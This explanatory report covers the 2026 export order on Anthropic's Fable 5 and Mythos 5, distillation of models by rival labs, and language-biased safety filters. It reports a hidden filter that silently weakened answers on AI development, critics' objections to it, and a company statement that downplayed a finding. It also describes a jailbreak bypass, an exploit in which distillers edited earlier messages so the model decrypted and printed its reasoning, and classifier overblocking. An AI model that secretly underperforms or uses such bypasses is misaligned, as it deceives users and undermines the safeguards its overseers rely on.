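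Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, first on its own apps and API and soon after through the cloud companies. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

### How an answer can count as an export

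An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the country's main licensing system for products with both civilian and military uses. The system's rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the bureau issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

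Under US law, an export can occur without anything crossing a border. If a company in Texas shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export, because she could take the knowledge home. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign.

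Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

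The second power is a weak basis for the order. A risk from the Russian military is a reason to keep the models from Russian agencies, but the order also covered civilians in countries such as Portugal. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

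Applying export law to a running model was also new. Earlier controls on AI had covered chips and, in a rule that the Trump administration abandoned in 2025, model weights. Fable 5 users receive only text. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked this power.

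The government could reply that access to a model amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review answers this by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as a release merely because someone might use them for distillation.

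The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a better argument for the government. An individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item, and the provider clearly releases the answer to whoever reads it. But Commerce's letter named the two models, not a kind of answer, so the licence requirement covered a Spaniard's request for a poem as well as a question about missile parts.

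In a letter dated 18 June, members of the House called the order a significant new application of export powers (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Five days later, Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week after the filing, so the court may never decide whether access to a model is an export.

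### A rule about foreigners that stopped Americans

Anthropic blocked its American users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its existing checks would have misclassified people. Under the Harvard Law Review's interpretation, the order covered both sending the model abroad and releasing it to foreigners in the United States, so Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location and legal status.

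| User | Barred by the order? | Result of an internet address check | Result of a passport check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio | No | Admitted | Admitted |
| Indian citizen in Texas with permanent US residence | No | Admitted | Wrongly refused |
| Canadian in Seattle on a work visa | Yes | Wrongly admitted | Refused |
| French doctor in Lyon | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| US citizen working in Rome | Probably | Refused | Probably wrongly admitted |

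Even with both checks combined, the Indian citizen in Texas would be refused unless she also proved her residence status. Anthropic asked only a small share of its users for identity documents at the time. Checking 30 million people in 90 minutes would have required it to process more than 5,000 every second.

Nationality was even harder to check for business customers. If a law firm in Chicago uses the API, Anthropic may not know that two of the firm's forty lawyers are British. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the restriction could reach any internal tool, automated agent or sales platform that passed requests to the models. A company might not know which of its programs did so, especially if a product switched to the newest model automatically. It would have had to identify those programs and then find out the nationality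 of everyone who used them.

The rule over-blocked because it was far broader than the danger the government cited. Nearly all foreign users had nothing to do with military intelligence. According to the MP Al Carns, Fable 5's users in Britain before the shutdown included hospitals, businesses and researchers. Because Anthropic could not apply the rule selectively, the shutdown also cut off Americans whom the rule allowed to keep using the models.

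Anthropic could in principle have reopened Fable 5 to people who proved that they were US citizens or permanent residents. That would have restored access for some of them within days or weeks, though foreign users would still have had no access. Anthropic would also have had to collect identity documents from ordinary users who wanted help with an essay or a spreadsheet.

### The dispute over the bypass

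White House adviser David Sacks gave the fullest account of the government's position. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had got past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. He wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused.

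A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the order, but White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking it to cooperate. Both sides agree that Amodei spoke to officials and that he considered the bypass narrow, so they may disagree only about whether those calls amounted to a warning.

Officials may also have been worried about China. The news site Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access, but Semafor could not say what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Anthropic's rules already barred users in China. A group that had evaded those rules might also have evaded a nationality check, but a shutdown would have cut off its access.

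Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company's first statement mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the demonstration code, which made the finding sound milder than it was. Still, if a Chinese model could do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from people in China protected very little in this instance. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

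These tests measured what one bypass had produced, but the government was also concerned about what the underlying model could do if someone found a broader one. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. By that reasoning, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards deserves more attention than a large gap in a weaker model's.

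Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, although nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. It therefore tried to make jailbreaks hard to find and watched for misuse, partly through 30-day logs. The company argued that no provider could release a new model if the government recalled models for every narrow bypass. This is a strong argument against the standard the government seemed to be applying, but it doesn't settle how wide a bypass would justify a recall.

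Bad relations between the government and Anthropic made the order harder to interpret. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company declined contract terms that would have let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security.

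### A filter in place of a ban

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 by adding another content classifier, which targets the behaviour Amazon reported. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic expects any information that gets through in the remaining cases to be too vague to help an attacker. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong".

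The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to recognise, so it does not estimate how Fable 5 would perform against a new one.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced the return but gave no rate. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained about tighter coding restrictions and blocked answers to basic biology questions. The biology blocks probably had a different cause, since Fable 5 had launched with nearly all biology queries blocked. The coding complaints fit Anthropic's description of the new classifier, which added to the safety margin set at launch.

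In effect, a filter on everyone's requests had replaced a ban by nationality. Under the order, the Canadian in Seattle could not use Fable 5 even to plan a holiday. In July she had the same access as her American colleagues, but when any of them asked for help with an ordinary bug, the answer might come from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

The filter addressed the reported danger better than excluding foreigners did, because a jailbreak works equally well for criminals in the United States and abroad. It also didn't require checking users' citizenship. But Anthropic had to examine the content of an even larger amount of harmless work, and the burden fell partly on American programmers, although the government had first tried to solve the problem by excluding foreigners.

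### The promises to the government

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may require a licence again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. The letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives neither Anthropic nor its customers a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

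Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. If a new model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before a broad release. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic does not explain whether a report of misuse could identify individual users, which matters to anyone whose harmless request a classifier has flagged.

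Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could match the results. With an agreed score, the two sides could have argued in June about something more specific than whether the bypass was "serious". But a score would not oblige the government to hold back, and providers who help write the scale have an interest in keeping scores low.

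### Other American models since June

The government does not appear to have issued another export order against a particular model, but it has influenced who gets access to new models. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

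OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the Trump administration approved the release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026). But a White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Two other people told CNBC, however, that the administration was now choosing who could use the latest models.

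The process is formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release and to agree on trusted early users, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But the June ban makes refusal risky. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow this process. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic as they would an ordinary licence application.

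The administration completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*). A foreign hospital or bank therefore had little basis for predicting whether it would get the next model at launch.

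In mid-November the bureau issued a general rule on remote access, but it applies to advanced chips and servers. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as closing a route around existing controls through data centres in third countries. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from places such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users. The rule is aimed at cases such as a Chinese company renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train its own model, and it is much narrower than a ban on every foreigner using Fable 5.

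### Europe and Asia weigh their dependence

Foreign politicians mostly took the shutdown as a warning about relying on American companies. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the episode a "wake-up call". Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised his country's regulators for putting safety ahead of building AI.

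The order deprived allied institutions of a defensive tool as well as a chatbot. Organisations in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Afterwards, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American supplier, for help with cybersecurity. The founder of the South Korean company Upstage called for as much self-reliance as possible.

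Chinese developers saw an opportunity in the shutdown. They publish the weights of many of their models, so a shutdown order cannot disable a customer's own copy. Shares in the Beijing company Z.ai rose by more than 30% on the first trading day after the shutdown, the same day it released a new open model. Gordon puts the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5.

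Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, doubt that most countries can end this dependence by building their own frontier AI. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of the leading models has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own servers, share resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

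Such a reserve would have been a weaker substitute for Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release in July. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 achieved full control in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap shows what a country would lose by losing access to a model like Mythos 5, and probably exaggerates the loss from the filtered Fable 5. A foreign government can also stop its companies from publishing the next version of an open model.

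### Beijing's own limits

China began to consider such a step within weeks. On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) carried the report, which also mentioned tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

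Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a power like Washington's because Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or decide who could use it. Their security concern resembled the American one. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, foreign hackers could use it against China. But a broad ban would lose Chinese companies the foreign customers they were winning with cheap, widely available models.

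The draft rules that followed on 16 October would control exports of 23 AI technologies rather than impose a broad ban, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The list includes some technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters. The rules would exempt technology that is already public, and access through an API, website or app even if the model behind the service contains controlled technology. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

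The draft draws the legal line roughly where American export law drew it before June. A designer in Lisbon could keep using DeepSeek's website without a nationality check, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install a controlled model on a customer's servers there.

From the day of the announcement, companies had to register certain overseas transfers, while the draft remained open for public comment until 15 November. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

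## Filters against distillation and rival AI development

Some of Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop other companies from copying the model or using it to build a rival. The requests they target are often harmless on their own, such as a coding exercise or a question about linking thousands of chips. To detect copying, Anthropic therefore relies heavily on how many requests arrive and which accounts send them. At launch, Anthropic also weakened some answers about AI development without telling users.

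### How one model learns from another

To distill a model, a company sends it a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to produce the same answers. At each step, the model being trained assigns a probability to the next token of the saved answer, and training reduces the following total:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the saved answer, given the prompt and earlier tokens)

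If the new model gives the right token a probability of 10%, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss, compared with about 0.7 at 50%. Over many answers, the new model learns the stronger model's way of working through a problem as well as its wording.

The stronger model can also help train another model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and is adjusted to score higher next time. A company can have Claude write the tasks or give the scores.

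AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2025 DeepSeek published small models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1 model. Anthropic objects when a competitor does this to Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that Chinese labs can use distillation to narrow the lead that US chip export controls are meant to protect. It adds that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

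Distillation gives a provider a reason to restrict access by country even when individual requests are harmless. A student in Chengdu practising Python and a lab in Beijing collecting Python answers to train a rival model may send the same prompt. Blocking the whole country stops both, unless the lab gets access another way.

### The accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had produced more than 16 million exchanges.

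| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, scores for other answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
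| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

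Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. The metadata would be better evidence of who used Claude than of why they used it. A company's engineers might also use Claude to write ordinary software, and they too would switch to a better model the day it came out. The counts may therefore include some use unrelated to distillation, though DeepSeek's requests for written-out reasoning are harder to explain that way.

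OpenAI and Google made similar reports that month. OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to get around its access limits. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

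The US government has gone further than the companies in its accusations. OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) records a US accusation in July that Moonshot had covertly copied an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September, names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies also list GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets and call distillation the core of these companies' AI development.

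The advisory is careless in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither had been released by mid-2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than four weeks in total by the time of the July accusation, so Moonshot would have had little time to do this.

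Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment in July. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September and called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That description is accurate, and Anthropic says much the same, but it doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts.

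### What a group of accounts reveals

CyberScoop reports that by July Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks. That averages about 27 exchanges per account per day. A programmer can easily send that many in a morning, so if the traffic was spread evenly, a limit on each account's use would have caught little of this campaign.

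The content of a single request is no more revealing. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it saw in the campaigns, in which the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

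Anthropic says it has built classifiers for these patterns and tools to find coordinated accounts, but it has not published how they work. A simple system could convert each prompt into a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, then group prompts with similar lists. It could then check whether the accounts behind each group share a payment card or network, or send requests at the same times. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

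Combining such signals can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distillation campaign, and campaign accounts are 20 times as likely as others to send repetitive prompts. An account that sends such prompts has only about a 2% chance of being part of a campaign. If campaign accounts are also 100 times as likely to share a payment card with dozens of others, an account with both features has a 67% chance.

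The second figure is correct only if the two signals are independent among honest users. They aren't independent in a university department where forty students run the same experiment and one grant pays for all their accounts. The experiment explains both the repetition and the shared card, so the second signal adds much less evidence than it would if they were independent.

This kind of detection also requires the provider to store records, so it can compare new prompts with earlier ones. Fingerprints would reveal less than full text, but a reviewer checking whether the forty students were honest would probably need to read some of their prompts. Anthropic cited attacks that span many requests as one reason for storing all Mythos-class traffic for 30 days.

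Resellers make distillation patterns harder to see. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A lab can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop than direct attacks. Those conversations came from real users, so there may be no campaign to detect.

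### Weaker answers without a notice

Anthropic announced a distillation classifier when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as would those flagged for cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic described a fourth filter, for requests about developing frontier language models, only in the 319-page system card.

Under the fourth filter, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, with no fallback and no notice. Anthropic listed three possible methods in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). It could alter the prompt before it reached the model, or add steering vectors, which are numbers that push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, to its internal activations. It could also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights that change how the model responds.

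The original system card estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The version revised on 11 June gives no percentage.

The 0.03% of traffic affected could have been a much larger share of some organisations' requests. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations and these sent an average amount of traffic, the filter would have weakened the answers to 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, as a busy AI lab might, the share would have been 3%. Engineers at these organisations would not have known which answers were weakened.

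Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model "categorically misaligned" if it became less intelligent without telling him, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes former White House adviser Dean Ball calling the approach "shockingly hostile". Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the filter would also hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

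Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the filter visible. It would then work like the other three.

### Narrow and hidden, or wide and visible

In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic described its original decision to hide the filter as a trade-off. People can probe a visible filter, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower, which let Anthropic launch quickly with what it said were very few false positives.

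Suppose a lab wants help with the software that coordinates a large training run. If the filter is visible, the lab can send fifty versions of its question, see which ones trigger a fallback, and reword its question to stay just outside the boundary. A hidden filter gives the lab no such signal. To prevent this evasion with a visible filter, Anthropic has to block more questions, including harmless ones. The full statement, copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, therefore warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while Anthropic improved the classifiers.

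The argument is plausible, but it probably overstates how much hiding the filter achieves against a well-funded lab. Such a lab can run the code it receives and measure whether it is slower than it should be. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers already use quality checks to detect countermeasures. A doctoral student is much less likely to test whether Fable 5 has been deliberately weakened, and might spend a week looking for the mistake in her own work. While the filter was hidden, Anthropic also had no good way to learn of the filter's errors, because users couldn't report false positives they couldn't see. Now that it is visible, they can report mistakes through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down in the apps or an appeal form for API requests.

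Three months later, the same agencies advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, so that the answers would be less useful for training. This is close to what Anthropic had abandoned. It targets copying rather than questions about AI development, but it would put a wrongly suspected user in the same position. An economist who has a model label 50,000 newspaper articles could publish results based on altered labels, whereas a refusal would have delayed her work but left her data intact.

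### Researchers and companies that look like distillers

Academic evaluations are easy to mistake for distillation. A team comparing models may send 10,000 exam questions in the same format, ask for the reasoning behind each answer and save everything. Unless the team explains its purpose, it differs from a distiller only in how it later uses the answers. When the fallback to Opus is visible, the team can at least drop Opus's answers, as one user pointed out in reply to Anthropic's statement. If Fable 5's answers had been weakened without notice, the team might have published a score for the model that was too low.

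Companies that generate test data have the same problem. A bank testing its own customer-service chatbot might ask Claude for 50,000 invented complaints, each slightly different, which requires a large number of similar prompts.

People who write training software are more likely to trigger the filter on AI development. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips among the tasks the filter covers. But a climate scientist who trains a weather model on 500 processors may need the same infrastructure as a lab building a chatbot. Anthropic says the classifiers narrowly target frontier language models and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

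Mistakes are likely in these cases, and nobody has published how often they happen. Anthropic says its distillation and AI-development classifiers had some of the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026, but gives no figures.

After the February campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had exploited these routes most often. As a result, honest users such as students and small companies now have to prove more about themselves when they sign up.

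### Limits on new API accounts

In September 2026 Anthropic began restricting what new API accounts can do with Claude's reasoning. Claude often reasons before it answers, and the API returns this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer can't read the block but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning.

Distillers had found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by changing the earlier part of a conversation and then sending the encrypted block back. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and the request fails if anything has changed.

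At first the rule covered only API accounts created on or after 31 August, and only when they used Fable 5.1 or one of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among them. But exempting older accounts made them more valuable to distillers, who could buy or steal them. The rule applies to every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released in November.

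Honest developers also edit earlier messages. A coding agent that has exchanged 200 messages with Claude might replace the first 150 with a summary to save space, and its next request would fail. The developer can switch to Anthropic's summarising tool or let the API discard the affected blocks. Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning, which can significantly increase the tokens the customer pays for.

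Even so, this check has advantages over guessing who is a distiller. It doesn't depend on the customer's country, and developers can find out in advance exactly what will trigger it. It may also work without stored conversations, because Anthropic could put a fingerprint of the earlier messages inside the encrypted block and compare it when the block returns. The company doesn't say whether it does this.

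### Safety or a commercial lead

Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it profits when rivals find it harder to catch up. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who try, as Goldman reports. Howard thinks this still advances the frontier and leaves more power with the company already ahead. Ball wrote that the hidden filter strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

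According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some critics of the February accusations called Anthropic hypocritical for objecting to training on its outputs, since AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work and treat this as fair use. Others saw the accusations as an attempt to win tighter American regulation of Chinese competitors.

Anthropic replies that faster progress elsewhere could be dangerous. In the system card, it worries about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", but admits that it is uncertain how severe this risk is. It also reports there that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's own researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. A smaller speed-up could still matter if many labs got it, but these findings make the filter less urgent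 than the biology classifiers.

The safety argument is stronger for distillation. If a lab copies Claude's abilities into its own model and publishes the weights, anyone can use them and nobody can recall them. Anthropic also loses customers to distillation, so it has both safety and commercial reasons to block it, and outsiders can't tell how much each one counts.

Safety and commercial interests diverge more clearly in the filter on AI development, which applies regardless of how careful the user's employer is. An American lab with strict safeguards gets the same fallback as a lab with none. If safety were the only concern, Anthropic could admit developers who meet a published safety standard, much as it gives vetted biologists access to stronger models. Its help page for Fable 5.1 mentions plans to widen access for cyberdefence and biology research, but not for AI development.

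## Language as a ground for blocking

The same request can get an answer in one language and a refusal in another. Users sometimes conclude that the provider is blocking people from their country, but the provider may not have released the feature in their language yet, or its content classifier may make more mistakes in that language.

In September 2024, Google's research tool NotebookLM gained a feature that could turn a user's documents into a spoken discussion, but only in English. Google extended it to more than 50 languages in April 2025. Until then, a Persian speaker in Toronto could use the feature in English like anyone else, but not in Persian.

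Language can also indicate location, and some geolocation firms record which language visitors choose on websites for this purpose. A provider could go further and restrict accounts that write in the language of a barred country. Anthropic's published regional rules depend on location and ownership, so writing in Chinese is not grounds for a ban under these rules. The hidden markers in Claude Code used time zones and server names, not language.

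### Permitted users whom a language rule would catch

Taiwan, Singapore, the United States and Canada, where Anthropic sells access, have about 29 million Chinese speakers between them. Taiwan has about 23 million people, nearly all of whom can read Chinese. About 1 million people in Singapore speak mainly Mandarin at home, and roughly 3.5 million people in the United States and 1.2 million in Canada speak a Chinese language. Iranian officials have put the number of Iranians abroad at about 4 million, though some of them speak a language other than Persian.

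The table estimates whom a rule against each language would flag. The two usage rates are invented.

| | Chinese | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers in permitted places | 29 million | 4 million |
| Permitted users, if 1 in 20 use the service | 1,450,000 | 200,000 |
| Population of China or Iran | 1.4 billion | 90 million |
| Barred users, if 1 in 1,000 get through | 1,400,000 | 90,000 |
| Share of flagged users who are permitted | 51% | 69% |

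Using Chinese is weaker evidence that someone is in China than population figures suggest. China has almost 50 times as many people as there are Chinese speakers in the four permitted places, but other checks already keep most people in China out, which lowers the share of barred users among those who reach the service. If ten times as many people in China got through, permitted users would make up only 9% of those flagged, but the rule would still flag the same 1.45 million of them.

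A rule against simplified characters would spare most people in Taiwan, who write traditional ones, but it would still block Singaporeans and many emigrants who use them. Barred users could avoid this or any other rule against Chinese text by writing in English, which would barely inconvenience a lab collecting Python answers.

### A complaint about Google's filter

In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, an Iranian developer complained that a filter in AI Studio, Google's site for building with its Gemini models, kept blocking harmless Persian prompts for a simulator project. The developer said the same request went through every time in English. The blocked attempts still counted towards a daily quota.

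This is one user's report. The developer guessed that Google treats nationalities differently, but the developer's nationality was the same in both attempts, so the comparison is evidence of an effect of language at most. The filter also seems to have been inconsistent. Another user said a harmless question passed after they replaced the digit "2" with the word "second", and a third user said blocked requests usually succeeded when retried once or twice.

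### Why classifiers make more mistakes in some languages

Developers have far more labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests in English than in most other languages. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), Meta's open classifier Llama Guard supports eight languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 13 languages and meant to cover 100. For the other 87, the classifier relies on their similarity to those 13.

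Many developers fill the gap with translations. *PolyGuard* (2025) presents a training set of 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, much of it machine-translated. Translation can lose the slang or cultural context that makes a phrase threatening or harmless.

Translating only some of a classifier's training examples can also make it flag harmless text in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI, describes an open classifier modelled on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful examples. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with danger and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated harmless examples as well, but had difficulty checking the translations. In a trial with Amharic, the model used for checking rejected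 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate, so the team stopped using that model for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

How models split text into tokens may also contribute. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) notes that non-English scripts need more tokens, so a 768-token limit cut off more non-English answers in its tests. A classifier with a fixed token limit would process less of a Hindi document than of its English translation.

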